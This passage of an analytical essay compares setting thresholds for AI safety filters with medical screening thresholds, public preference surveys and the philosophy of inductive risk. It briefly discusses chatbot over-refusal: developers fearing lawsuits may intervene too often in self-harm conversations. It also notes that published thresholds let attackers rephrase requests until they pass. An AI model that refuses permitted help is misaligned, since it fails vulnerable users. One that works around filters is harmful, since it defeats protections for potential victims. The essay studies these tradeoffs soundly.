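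Alleged failures in this category have led to lawsuits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida did in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms. The company says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

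The complaints contain accusations, and a court would have to decide what the chatbot wrote, whether it contributed to the harm, and whether OpenAI misled the public about the risks. OpenAI could have a low miss rate and still have promised more safety than it delivered, or a high miss rate without having caused a particular death.

The lawsuits couldn't show how often ChatGPT fails even if every allegation were true, because they describe selected cases out of an unknown total. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, which would be 500,000 in a billion messages. A system that handled 99% of those well would still handle 5,000 badly. Some of the people involved might come to serious harm, and their families might sue, even though 99% recall would look excellent in a benchmark.

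Developers who mainly fear lawsuits will also tend to intervene too often in conversations about self-harm. If someone dies after a long conversation with a chatbot, the family may have a transcript and a reason to sue. Someone who wanted to talk about suicidal thoughts and got a refusal will rarely have either, even if the refusal made things worse. Such developers may not measure the harm their interventions do to the people they are trying to protect.

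## How medical screening programmes set thresholds

Doctors who run screening programmes have to count the harm done by false alarms as well as by misses, although lawsuits mostly draw attention to misses. They test large numbers of people, most of whom don't have the disease. A low threshold for follow-up finds more disease, but it also sends more healthy people for procedures that can be unpleasant or risky. Health services have debated these thresholds in public for decades, and they publish enough figures for outsiders to work out the benefits and harms of changing one.

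### Treatment thresholds and net benefit

Doctors often have to choose a treatment before they are sure of the diagnosis. They may treat a patient for malaria even when malaria isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy, as *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* points out. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, give the rule as

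treat if the probability of disease > 1 / (1 + benefit / harm)

This is the cost rule for filters in another form. The benefit is how much treatment helps someone who has the disease, and the harm is how much it hurts someone who doesn't. Djulbegovic and colleagues described several patients to 41 people, nearly all of them practising doctors. Fewer chose to treat when the benefit was smaller relative to the harm, as the rule predicts. However, a model that also included intuition and regret fitted their choices better.

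*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) adds the option of testing before treatment, which replaces the single threshold with two. Suppose that treating a sick patient does 9 units of good, treating a healthy one does 1 unit of harm, and the test itself does 0.1 units of harm to each person tested. The test detects 90% of sick patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. Doing nothing is best if the probability of disease is below 2.4%, testing is best between 2.4% and 44%, and treating without a test is best above 44%. In a safety system, the same calculation could set the range of scores in which the classifier defers to a human reviewer.

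To compare whole tests, doctors can use net benefit, which *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) introduced for this purpose. With N patients and a threshold probability t,

net benefit = TP / N − (FP / N) × t / (1 − t)

The last fraction is an exchange rate. At a threshold of 10% it is 1/9, so nine false positives cancel out one true positive.

Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, give the example of 100 men with a suspicious blood test, 25 of whom have aggressive prostate cancer. Doctors could biopsy all 100, or only the 72 who test positive for a new marker. The second policy finds 22 of the 25 cancers and avoids 25 unnecessary biopsies. The table gives the net benefit of each policy, expressed as the equivalent number of cancers found per 100 men if there were no unnecessary biopsies.

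| Threshold | Most biopsies acceptable to find one cancer | Biopsy everyone | Biopsy if the marker is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 21.1 | 19.4 |
| 10% | 10 | 16.7 | 16.4 |
| 20% | 5 | 6.3 | 9.5 |

The marker becomes the better policy at a threshold of about 11%, where avoiding 25 biopsies is worth missing three cancers. A decision curve plots these figures over a range of thresholds, so doctors only have to rule out unreasonable thresholds rather than agree on an exact one. In the example, a urologist rejects thresholds below 5%, partly because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection, and can't imagine many patients refusing a biopsy at a risk above 20%. If one policy is best over the whole range from 5% to 20%, disagreement about how to weigh biopsies against missed cancers within that range doesn't affect the choice.

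A single decision curve for each filter would show a higher net benefit for Filter A than for Filter B at every threshold, because both have 1,000 false alarms and A catches 145 more harmful prompts. But these curves would count an insult and a weapons request equally, so a separate calculation for weapons is more informative. If a third of each filter's false alarms come from weapons detection, Filter B catches 17 weapons prompts and raises 333 false alarms. Its weapons detection has a positive net benefit only if a miss is more than about 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Filter A catches 6 weapons prompts, so a miss would have to be more than about 56 times as bad. Below those ratios, the developer would do better to switch weapons detection off. Recall would not show this for either filter, because it doesn't count false alarms.

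### England's bowel cancer threshold

People aged 50 to 74 in England receive a bowel cancer screening kit by post every two years and return a stool sample. A laboratory measures the blood in it, and the programme invites anyone above a threshold for more tests, usually a colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera and can remove polyps, growths that may turn into cancer. The threshold has been 120 micrograms of haemoglobin per gram of stool. England is lowering it to 80 in a rollout that should finish by March 2028, according to the UK National Screening Committee's statement *More sensitive bowel cancer screening test implemented* (2026). Scotland has always used 80, and Wales has already moved to it.

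The government commissioned the University of Sheffield to model the consequences. The table gives annual estimates from Whyte and Sun (2025), *Model Health and Resource Consequences of Reducing the Faecal Immunochemical Test (FIT)*. The last column compares each threshold with 120 once the programme has run for about 25 years.

| Threshold | Positive results | Follow-up procedures | Cancers found | Bleeds and perforations | Deaths prevented in the long term |
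|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 102,551 | 132,955 | 6,292 | 133 | |
| 100 | 118,093 | 153,106 | 6,624 | 154 | 388 |
| 80 | 139,566 | 180,945 | 6,955 | 182 | 867 |
| 60 | 172,250 | 223,318 | 7,286 | 224 | 1,486 |
| 40 | 232,652 | 301,629 | 10,763 | 303 | 2,343 |
| 20 | 393,667 | 510,382 | 12,088 | 511 | 3,706 |

Lowering the threshold from 120 to 80 would produce 36% more positive results, find 663 more cancers a year in the short term and eventually prevent 867 deaths a year. About 28,300 more people would attend follow-up each year. Roughly one in 11 of them would have cancer or a high-risk polyp, and there would be 49 more bowel bleeds or perforations.

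The estimate of 663 cancers is based on very little data. Doctors in England don't follow up screening results below 120, so the programme's records can't show how many of those people have cancer. Whyte and Sun instead used a 2014 pilot study that followed up everyone at 20 or above and found 73 cancers. They estimated by interpolation that 38 of these were in people with results above 120 and 42 in people with results above 80, so the predicted increase depends on a difference of four cancers. Small numbers also explain the jump in the table between 60 and 40, since 21 of the 73 cancers happened to fall in that range. Whyte and Sun acknowledge considerable uncertainty and plan to improve the estimates with newer data, including results from Scotland.

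Early results are at least consistent with the direction of change the model predicted. NHS England's *NHS to detect and prevent thousands more bowel cancers* reports that eight services that adopted the lower threshold early have found over 60 additional cancers and nearly 500 high-risk polyps.

The number of cancers found can also be a misleading measure of success. In the long-term model, lowering the threshold from 120 to 20 barely raises the number of cancers that screening finds, from 3,686 to 3,709 a year, and the share of follow-up examinations that find cancer falls from 4.0% to 1.2%. Yet the lower threshold cuts the total number of bowel cancers from about 39,000 a year to 30,700, because doctors remove more polyps before they turn into cancer. The committee therefore uses quality-adjusted life years, which weight years of life by health and so combine prevention, earlier treatment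 and the harm done by screening. A moderation team that judged itself by the number of posts it removed could similarly undervalue strict enforcement if it discouraged people from posting violations.

The right threshold for a test also depends on who takes it. For people with symptoms of bowel cancer, national guidance recommends further investigation at a result of only 10. They are already more likely to have cancer, so a small amount of blood is a stronger reason for a colonoscopy. OpenAI follows the same logic when it is more cautious with accounts it considers higher risk.

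### Why the threshold is still above 20

The committee has aimed for a much lower threshold since 2018. UK NSC's *Note of the meeting held on the 29 June 2018* (2018) recommends "an adjustable threshold with an aim to move to 20ug/g, when capacity allows". A paper prepared for the same meeting, UK NSC's *Bowel cancer Screening* (2018), proposed starting at a manageable threshold and lowering it over time. It cited an earlier Sheffield model in which screening at the lowest possible threshold, down to 20, was the most cost-effective approach. Cancer Research UK fairly describes 20 as the committee's "optimal" threshold. But the pilot study did not follow up anyone with a result below 20, so it can't directly show whether an even lower threshold would be better.

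The supply of colonoscopies limits how low the threshold can be set. At a threshold of 20, England would need about 510,000 follow-up procedures a year, nearly four times as many as at 120. Bowel Cancer UK says that 20 would be the best threshold if colonoscopy capacity were unlimited, but that the UK doesn't have enough clinical staff. In Scotland, health officials monitor the service and can adjust the threshold to keep the number of people who need a colonoscopy within its capacity.

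The threshold of 80 is higher than the committee wants because staff are scarce. It doesn't mean that officials consider the extra colonoscopies at a threshold of 20 more harmful than the cancers they would find. On the Sheffield figures, about one in eight of the additional people examined would have cancer or a high-risk polyp. A moderation company with too few reviewers might also have to set a higher threshold than it would like. If it presented that threshold as its judgement of the risks, customers and regulators wouldn't know that hiring more reviewers could prevent more harm.

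People who test positive in screening also compete for colonoscopies with patients who have symptoms and with people whom doctors monitor after finding polyps. In 2023, doctors found cancer in 9.7% of examinations after a positive screening test but in only 0.5% of monitoring examinations. Whyte and Sun suggest comparing these rates and estimating the net monetary benefit of one more colonoscopy for each use. A manager with a fixed number of colonoscopies should move them to the use where one more would do the most good. The equivalent for a safety system is to move reviewers between harm categories until another hour of work would prevent about the same amount of harm in each, though recall could then differ widely between categories.

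Another way to ease the constraint is to use more than two outcomes. NIHR's *New pathways could improve bowel screening programme* summarizes a study which estimated that a threshold of 120 misses 51% of bowel cancers. A threshold of 20 would miss only 18%, but it would send 7.8% of the people screened for a colonoscopy. The researchers suggest matching the response to the amount of blood:

- None detectable: the next test in three years.
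- Very low: the next test in two years, as now.
- Low: a repeat test in three months.
- Medium: an examination of the lower bowel only, with another stool test.
- High: a full colonoscopy.

The researchers haven't yet worked out the thresholds or shown that the scheme is safe. The idea resembles Anthropic's use of a weaker model for doubtful biology questions.

### Separate decisions for each disease

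Screening committees don't try to detect every disease equally well. At the meeting where it recommended more sensitive bowel screening, the UK NSC decided against national screening for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a group of lung conditions that make breathing difficult. About 3 million people in the UK have the disease, but only a million have a diagnosis. The committee was concerned about the number of false positives, doubted that a breathing test would persuade people to stop smoking, and had no randomized trials showing that finding more cases through screening would improve patients' health.

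Newborn screening is the closest medical parallel to a filter with many harm categories, because laboratories test one blood sample from each baby for dozens of rare disorders. The US government's recommended panel has 40 core conditions and 26 secondary ones. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS moves to standardize newborn health screenings* reports that American programmes screen more than 3.6 million babies a year and identify about 12,900 with heritable conditions. According to The Medical Biochemistry Page's *Recommended Newborn Screening Panel*, officials choose conditions by the potential net benefit of screening, states' ability to carry it out and the availability of effective treatment. These criteria don't include equal sensitivity across conditions.

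Each laboratory must also choose a cut-off for each disorder. It usually compares samples from healthy babies and confirmed patients, then adjusts the cut-off over time to reduce errors, as *The Importance of Assay Imprecision near the Screen Cutoff for Newborn Screening* explains. *Prediction of congenital hypothyroidism based on initial screening thyroid-stimulating-hormone* shows the tradeoff for an underactive thyroid, which can cause lasting intellectual disability if doctors don't treat it early. Its data come from about 445,000 babies in Ontario, where the cut-off was 17.

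| Cut-off | Affected babies found | Healthy babies flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 296 | 245 | 55% | About 100% |
| 20 | 248 | 92 | 73% | 84% |
| 30 | 198 | 13 | 94% | 67% |
| 50 | 157 | 2 | 99% | 53% |

Ontario's cut-off flagged 48 more affected babies and 153 more healthy ones than a cut-off of 20, or about three false alarms for each additional case. That seems worthwhile when treatment can prevent a lifelong disability. But the recall of 100% is assumed, because nobody checked for the disorder in babies who tested negative.

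Programmes tolerate far more false alarms for congenital adrenal hyperplasia, a hormone disorder that can kill a baby within weeks. In American data covering about 1.56 million babies, *Newborn Screening Protocols and Positive Predictive Value for Congenital Adrenal Hyperplasia* reports 3,217 positive results and 93 confirmed cases, a precision of 2.9%. Precision also depends on how rare a disorder is and how well the test detects it, so such figures should not be turned directly into severity weights. The states' cut-offs for this disorder also vary widely, from 25 to 75 in some of the largest programmes, although the disease is equally severe in every state.

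A few disorders can cause most of a screening panel's false alarms. In the Netherlands in 2016, laboratories screened for 19 disorders and wrongly flagged 0.24% of babies, according to *Reliability of Neonatal Screening Results*. Eleven disorders, which laboratories detect with the same accurate technique, caused only a tenth of those false alarms. Better tests for the other eight could spare many parents long-lasting anxiety without any loss of recall. Similarly, a filter's developer should find out which harm categories cause its false alarms before raising every threshold.

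Very rare disorders are as hard to evaluate as Filter A's weapons category. *Newborn Screening for Long-Chain 3-Hydroxyacyl-CoA Dehydrogenase and Mitochondrial Trifunctional Protein Deficiencies* reviews ten studies of two related disorders, covering nearly four million babies. The studies found 23 cases, and precision ranged from 0% to 100%. Nobody knows how many cases they missed, because they didn't systematically follow up babies who tested negative. An official trying to raise the screening panel's lowest recall might not be able to tell which disorder had it.

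A developer who applied the medical approach to a safety filter would ask, for each category, whether lowering the threshold would prevent enough harm to justify the additional false alarms. The gap between Filter A's recall of 0.95 for harassment and 0.30 for weapons would not matter in itself. Filter A's weapons threshold might well be too high, but the reason would be the harm that the missed requests could do.

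### Differences between patients and prompts

A positive screening result leads to a more accurate test, whereas a filter's decision is often final. *Development of Strategies to Decrease False Positive Results in Newborn Screening* stresses that a positive result is not a diagnosis and that doctors must do further tests. A precision of 3% may be acceptable when the 97% of families who receive a false positive have some anxious days and another blood test. If a chatbot refused requests at that precision, 97% of the refused requests would be harmless, and most would get no second review. Low medical thresholds are therefore a better guide for sending items to review than for blocking them.

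Doctors also learn from follow-up examinations which positive results were right, but a developer has no equally reliable way to learn what a user intended. Neither can directly count the cases missed below the threshold. The bowel pilot addressed this by following up people whose results were well below the threshold later used in practice. Developers could similarly have people label a random sample of the prompts a filter lets through, with extra samples from just below the threshold.

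Tumours don't try to avoid detection, so a health service can publish its screening threshold without making cancers harder to detect. Publishing a filter's threshold, however, might help someone adjust a request until it passes. Repeated screening gives the programme another chance to find a slow-growing polyp it missed two years earlier, whereas repeated attempts at a filter favour the attacker. Medical experience is a better guide to filtering self-harm messages, because most of their senders aren't trying to get past the filter.

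The evidence that screening helps is also much stronger than the evidence that safety filters do. In randomized trials, an earlier stool test and a camera examination of the lower bowel both reduced deaths from bowel cancer. Developers can count the harmful prompts a filter blocks, but they rarely know how many injuries or deaths this prevented. Without that knowledge, they can't set a threshold by its effect on health, as the committee tries to do, and have to rely on rough severity weights.

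The most important difference is that both kinds of error in screening fall mainly on the same person. Someone invited for a colonoscopy can decline, or accept a small risk of injury for a chance of finding their own cancer early. About a quarter of people with a positive bowel test in England don't attend the follow-up. The UK National Screening Committee won't consider a programme that offers no prospect of benefit to the person screened. The person screened doesn't always bear the harm or make the choice, since an unnecessary colonoscopy can delay someone else's, and parents decide for their newborn babies.

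A doctor can ask a patient how many unnecessary biopsies would be worth one cancer found early, because the same patient risks both errors. For self-harm, a developer could put a similar question to people who have had suicidal thoughts, since they also face both the misses and the false alarms. For weapons, a false alarm affects the student who gets a refusal, while a miss affects the stranger who might be attacked. They would probably give different answers, and the formula for net benefit can't determine whose answer to use.

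## What people say they want when errors must be traded

For decades, health researchers have asked people how they would weigh misses against false alarms, and have found that much of the public accepts many false alarms to prevent a death. Studies of content moderation address the question less directly. They show that people are stricter about some kinds of harmful content than others, and that they disagree about how strict to be.

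### False positives per life saved

In *US women's attitudes to false positive mammography results*, Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues (2000) asked 479 American women who had never had breast cancer how many false positives they would accept for each life that breast screening saved. Of these women, 63% would accept 500 or more, and 37% would accept 10,000 or more. The team estimated that the real number was between 30 and 200.

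The answer of 10,000 is hard to take literally. By the team's figures, screening 1,000 women for 12 years saves two to six lives. Even if the women had a mammogram every year and all 12,000 results were false positives, there would be at most 6,000 false positives per life saved. The women who chose 10,000 probably meant that false positives shouldn't count when a life is at stake. In the same survey, 62% didn't want to consider false positives when deciding about screening.

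Having had an unnecessary biopsy doesn't seem to change how many false positives women would accept. Among the 76 women who had had one, 39% would accept 10,000 or more. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that the reassurance of not having cancer makes up for the biopsy. A chatbot's refusal offers no such reassurance. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found in an experiment that people were less satisfied with refusals than with hallucinations (answers the AI made up), even though they rated the hallucinations as less accurate than genuine answers. The experiment tested general refusals to answer, not safety refusals, but its results suggest that tolerance of medical false alarms may not carry over to chatbots.

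The number of false positives people accept also depends on what they get in return. *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* describes a European study of about 1,000 women, over 60% of whom would accept a 20% false positive rate for a 3% chance of detecting cancer. That is about seven false positives for each cancer found, though some might have accepted more.

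A discrete choice experiment makes respondents trade one outcome against another by having them choose repeatedly between options that differ in several ways at once. A survey that asks only about false positives lets them accept any number without giving anything up. *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening* (Dennison, Wright and colleagues, 2026) reports a discrete choice experiment with 1,018 people in the UK. Each participant answered nine questions, each time choosing one of two screening programmes for an unnamed cancer or no screening. The programmes differed in how many cancers and deaths they prevented, how many false positives and false negatives they produced, and how many people received treatment for a cancer that would never have made them ill.

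The team used the choices to estimate a weight for each outcome. The weights imply that a missed cancer was about as bad as 11 false positives, and a death about as bad as 140. The published weights are rounded, so the first figure could be from 9 to 15 and the second from about 110 to 200. Under the cost rule, a ratio of 11 gives a threshold of about 8%. The figure for a death is well below the 500 or more that most of the American women accepted. The two studies differ in country, date and type of cancer, but having to choose probably explains some of the gap.

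People varied widely around these averages. About two-thirds of the participants cared mainly about preventing deaths, and the team's model predicts that they would probably choose screening, despite its harms, even if it prevented no deaths and no cancers. It makes little sense to derive an exchange rate from their choices. About a quarter weighed benefits against harms, and the rest had no clear priorities.

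Hypothetical answers also predict behaviour poorly. The model predicted that 9% to 50% of people would attend a programme like breast screening, depending on the sample, but about 70% of those invited in England attend. Real decisions also depend on things the experiment left out, such as people's attitudes to the health service. Most participants found the task difficult, and the researchers can't tell how many understood it. They had removed three comprehension questions because people found them intimidating and gave up.

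The wording of a question can make the same error rate sound better or worse. *Preferences for multi-cancer tests (MCTs) in primary care* told family doctors that the risk of cancer after a positive result was 20%, but told the public that the same test "gets it wrong 8 out of 10 times" when it reports a cancer. The public version also described a negative result, which carried a 4% risk of cancer, as "rarely" wrong. This wording may have made misses seem less important.

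### Which harmful posts to remove

In *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues (2023) tested how the public would moderate false or misleading posts. They used a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies the details of a case to see which ones change people's decisions. In late 2021, each of 2,564 Americans decided in 16 cases whether to remove the posts and whether to suspend the account.

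| Topic | Removed the posts | Suspended the account |
|---|---|---|
| Holocaust denial | 71% | 51% |
| Election denial | 69% | 49% |
| Opposition to vaccines | 66% | 44% |
| Climate change denial | 58% | 35% |

People treat categories differently. Changing the topic from climate change denial to Holocaust denial raised the chance of removal by 13 percentage points, while changing the consequences from none to severe, such as deaths in a riot, raised it by 9 points. Severity mattered slightly more than topic in decisions to suspend an account. Kozyreva and colleagues interpret the results as supporting moderation based on the consequences of content. The larger effect of topic on removal fits this interpretation less well, unless respondents assumed that Holocaust denial does harm beyond what the cases described.

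Respondents also disagreed widely. Only a small minority of Democrats chose to leave the posts up. Republicans were almost evenly divided on three of the topics, and most would have left climate change denial up. Of all respondents, 47% chose protecting free expression over stopping disinformation. Different beliefs about the facts could explain part of the gap between the parties, but the gap remained among people whose beliefs were accurate.

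The experiment doesn't show how people weigh misses against false alarms, because respondents knew that every post was false or misleading and knew its consequences. A filter must classify posts without this information and will sometimes remove a true one. Someone who would delete every post denying the Holocaust might still object to a filter that deleted ten history lessons for each denial it caught. No published moderation experiment appears to vary the numbers of misses and false alarms directly.

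Surveys also show that people prefer milder measures, which make a false alarm less harmful. In *User Attitudes to Content Moderation in Web Search* (2023), about 85% of respondents supported warning users about misleading or offensive results. Fewer supported making such results less visible (64% for misleading content and 54% for offensive content). The raters in *Remove, Reduce, Inform* (2022) reached no consensus about what platforms should do with many of the news articles. However, their average judgements of how misleading and harmful an article was predicted what the majority wanted, so a severity weight could match majority opinion and still leave many people dissatisfied.

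Preferences also differ between countries and between similar questions. The University of Oxford's *Majority support moderation on social media platforms, global survey shows* describes a survey of about 13,500 people in ten countries, who generally wanted some moderation. *Public attitudes on content moderation and freedom of expression*, a summary by the German research institute bidt, lists Germany among the countries that emphasize free expression over preventing harm, but also among those that strongly prefer content control when the question is about misinformation.

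One response to this disagreement is to let people choose their own settings. *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* (2023) cites a survey of 983 American adults in which 52.4% preferred a personal setting to platform-wide moderation of hate speech. This works best when the person who chooses the setting is the one who sees the content. It wouldn't work for weapons requests, because the people who loosened the filter wouldn't be the ones at risk.

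### Inferring weights from choices between filters

People who can't say how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm may still know which of two filters they would rather have. Metric elicitation uses such choices to work out the weights they imply. Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*. By the cost rule, each ratio of costs has its own best threshold, so a researcher who finds the threshold a person likes best also learns the ratio. In the simplest case, the search works like this:

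1. Start with all thresholds from 0 to 1, and calculate the classifier's errors at five evenly spaced thresholds.
2. Show the person the results for neighbouring thresholds, two at a time, and ask which is better.
3. Keep the half of the range that must contain the person's favourite, and repeat until the range is narrow.
4. Take the middle of the range, t. A miss is then (1 − t) / t times as bad as a false alarm.

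Hiranandani and colleagues prove that the number of questions grows no faster than necessary as the researcher asks for more precision, and that the method still works when some answers are inconsistent.

Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, were the first to try metric elicitation on people. Ten graduates aged 25 to 28 compared systems for diagnosing cancer. All ten thought that missing a cancer was worse than a false alarm, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. Their choices implied that it was between 1.8 and 31 times as bad, with a median of about 6.5. For nine of the ten, the implied ratio correctly predicted at least 13 of 15 further answers. Ali and colleagues didn't compare metric elicitation with a simpler method, such as asking people to guess the ratio, so it isn't clear how much it adds.

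The search was also too coarse for very severe harms because it stopped when the range of thresholds was about 0.03 wide. The two participants with the highest ratio, 31, could have had true ratios anywhere from 20 to 63. Someone who thought a miss was 99 times as bad as a false alarm would have got a ratio of at most 63.

The same approach can show how a person's choice between Filters A and B reflects the weight they give to different errors. Someone who prefers B and considers harassment and self-harm misses equally bad must consider a weapons miss worse than either by a factor of more than about 14, the break-even ratio calculated earlier.

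A researcher can narrow this down by making B worse. Suppose B missed 429 harassment prompts instead of 255. It would miss 11 fewer weapons prompts than A but 330 more of the other two kinds combined, so it would be better only if a weapons miss were more than 30 times as bad as one of the others. If the person now switches to A, they consider a weapons miss between 14 and 30 times as bad. A version of B with 341 harassment misses would test whether their weight is above or below 22.

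The first choice reveals much less if the person weighs harassment and self-harm differently. Someone who thinks a self-harm miss is 5 times as bad as a harassment miss, and a weapons miss 10 times as bad, would also choose B. Each category therefore needs its own series of questions. The cancer search took up to 20 comparisons to find one ratio, so a policy with 13 categories could require 260.

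The method also assumes that people have a fixed exchange rate between errors. A person might instead have a recall floor, rejecting Filter A because they think no filter should miss most weapons requests, however well it handles harassment. The procedure would still produce a weight for this person, but that weight might wrongly predict their next choice. The way the researcher presents the results can also affect the choice. A looks much better when the researcher shows total misses (155 against 300), but its 0.30 recall for weapons stands out when the researcher shows recall by category. Participants in the cancer test asked to see rates as well as counts, and showing both would be fairest here.

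### What AI developers have asked the public

AI developers have asked the public how their models should behave, but they have mostly asked about rules. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project invited 1,002 American adults to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The team used the most widely supported statements to train a model. It showed less social bias than a model trained on Anthropic's own principles and did equally well on tests of helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious subjects, it tended to reframe them positively instead of refusing.

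Huang and colleagues tried to prevent a majority from outvoting a minority. They divided participants into two groups by their voting patterns and multiplied the shares of each group that agreed with a statement. A statement that 86% of both groups supported would score 0.74, above the cut-off of about 0.72. A statement with 95% support in the larger group and 70% in the smaller would score only 0.67 and fail, despite having about the same overall support. Like the geometric mean of category recalls, this rule gives extra weight to the lower figure. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) still describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That description seems accurate for people whose views are too rare to form one of the two groups.

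OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible responses to each prompt. The company compared their rankings with those of a model applying its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80% of the time, and disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that participants didn't weigh principles against each other. They might, for example, have judged erotic content without considering children's safety.

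In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), the same participants also rated what each response should do or avoid on a scale from −10 to 10. These ratings measure how strongly people feel, which a vote for or against doesn't. But someone who rates one feature 10 and another 5 hasn't said that an error on the first is twice as bad. In a follow-up study, scores based on the ratings predicted which response a person would prefer only a little over 60% of the time, when guessing would be right 50% of the time.

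Meta's forums gave people more time to think. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes a weekend discussion in October 2023 among 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants read arguments for and against 38 proposals and could question experts. One of the 12 headings covered whether chatbots should be allowed to discuss topics that some people find offensive, but none covered how often it would be acceptable for chatbots to get such decisions wrong. People who didn't use chatbots were much less supportive of offensive chatbots than users were, though differences between the two groups generally narrowed after discussion. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum on Generative AI* describes the next forum, in October 2024, where participants discussed how AI agents should personalize their services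 and interact with users.

None of these exercises appears to have included a question about how many refusals of harmless requests people would accept to stop one more harmful response. Even if almost everyone agreed that a chatbot should be as helpful as possible and should never help anyone build a weapon, the developer still wouldn't know whether to set the threshold at 0.5 or 0.01. The public can discuss error rates, though. When researchers asked 100 people what mattered most in a test for ovarian cancer, false positives and false negatives were among the top four answers, according to *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening*.

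Developers would probably need to ask people more than once. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* reports that many of the funded teams found that public opinion changed frequently, even from day to day. A threshold that closely followed such answers would be unstable.

### Harms that few respondents face

A survey of the general public mostly reaches people who will never suffer the most serious harms a filter is meant to stop. In a sample of 1,000 adults, many may have been insulted online, but few will have received a death threat or recently considered suicide. Respondents might favour Filter A because it prevents the harm they know best. Their average answer could hide the views of people at risk, much as pooled recall hides a weak category. Grouping respondents by opinion, as in the Anthropic experiment, wouldn't necessarily help, because people at risk of suicide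 could belong to either group.

The screening surveys only partly address this. The American women who had had a false positive answered much like the others, so the women's tolerance of false positives didn't come from inexperience. But Schwartz and colleagues excluded women who had had breast cancer, including any whose cancer a mammogram had missed, so their survey can't show whether experiencing a miss changes the answers.

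People find it difficult to judge rare catastrophes. The same survey asked women whether they would want treatment for ductal carcinoma in situ, a breast abnormality that sometimes becomes invasive cancer. When the chance of invasive cancer was 1%, 42% chose treatment, and when it was 33%, 78% did. The share choosing treatment less than doubled, although the risk was 33 times as high. Some women may reasonably want treatment at any risk, but others may not have distinguished clearly between a small chance and a large one.

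For weapons requests, respondents would also have to guess the chance that a missed request leads to an attack. If one person thinks one miss in 10,000 causes a death and another thinks one in a million does, their severity weights will differ a hundredfold even if they value lives equally. If a survey asks only for the overall weight, researchers can't tell whether respondents disagree about values or about facts. Kozyreva and colleagues avoided this problem by telling respondents what each post had led to. Developers could similarly ask the public how bad various outcomes would be and ask experts how likely they are, but experts have little evidence about how likely the worst attacks are.

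## Who should set the tradeoff, and by what procedure

A developer has to set a filter's thresholds even when the public disagrees and experts have little evidence. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s that such choices can't be purely technical because they involve inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. Their argument is a reason not to leave the thresholds to engineers alone.

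### Why a threshold is a value judgement

Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In his examples, we would want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Setting a filter's threshold requires the same kind of judgment, since a threshold of 0.01 is right only if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

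Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), showed that the problem arises well before the final decision. In one example, pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers from a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and counted different numbers of tumours because some growths were borderline. Counting those growths as tumours risks a false alarm about dioxin, while leaving them out risks missing a danger. People who label training data face the same choice. When Harsh and colleagues changed the toxicity score at which an item counted as unsafe, a different guardrail model had the highest F1 score.

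Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do. A batch of polio vaccine might be safe enough for animals but not for children, so no single verdict would suit both uses.

A classifier that returns scores follows Jeffrey's advice. A filter can't, because each prompt either reaches the model or doesn't, so someone has to choose the score at which prompts are blocked. Adding human review or a weaker model gives the filter a third option but requires two thresholds instead of one. Following Jeffrey's advice therefore moves the value judgement from the people who build the classifier to the people who use it, though not entirely, since the scores still depend on what the labellers counted as harmful.

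### Six possible decision-makers

The people who might set the thresholds differ in what they know, what pressures they face and what right they have to decide for others.

| | Useful knowledge | Pressures | Right to decide for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Error rates, scores, attempted attacks | Lawsuits, lost customers | Weak, especially for strangers who never use the product |
| Deploying business | Its audience, and what a refusal costs them | Complaints, cost of review | Fair for its own product, within limits |
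| Individual user | Their own tolerance | Sometimes an intention to misuse the product | None, but can decide what they see themselves |
| Regulator or legislature | Evidence from many companies, often late | Lobbying, blame for visible disasters | Strong |
| Independent board | The cases that people bring to it | Dependence on its funder | Depends on who set it up |
| Citizens' panel | How bad people think each outcome is | The way organizers frame the questions | Moderate, since its members are typical citizens but nobody elected them |

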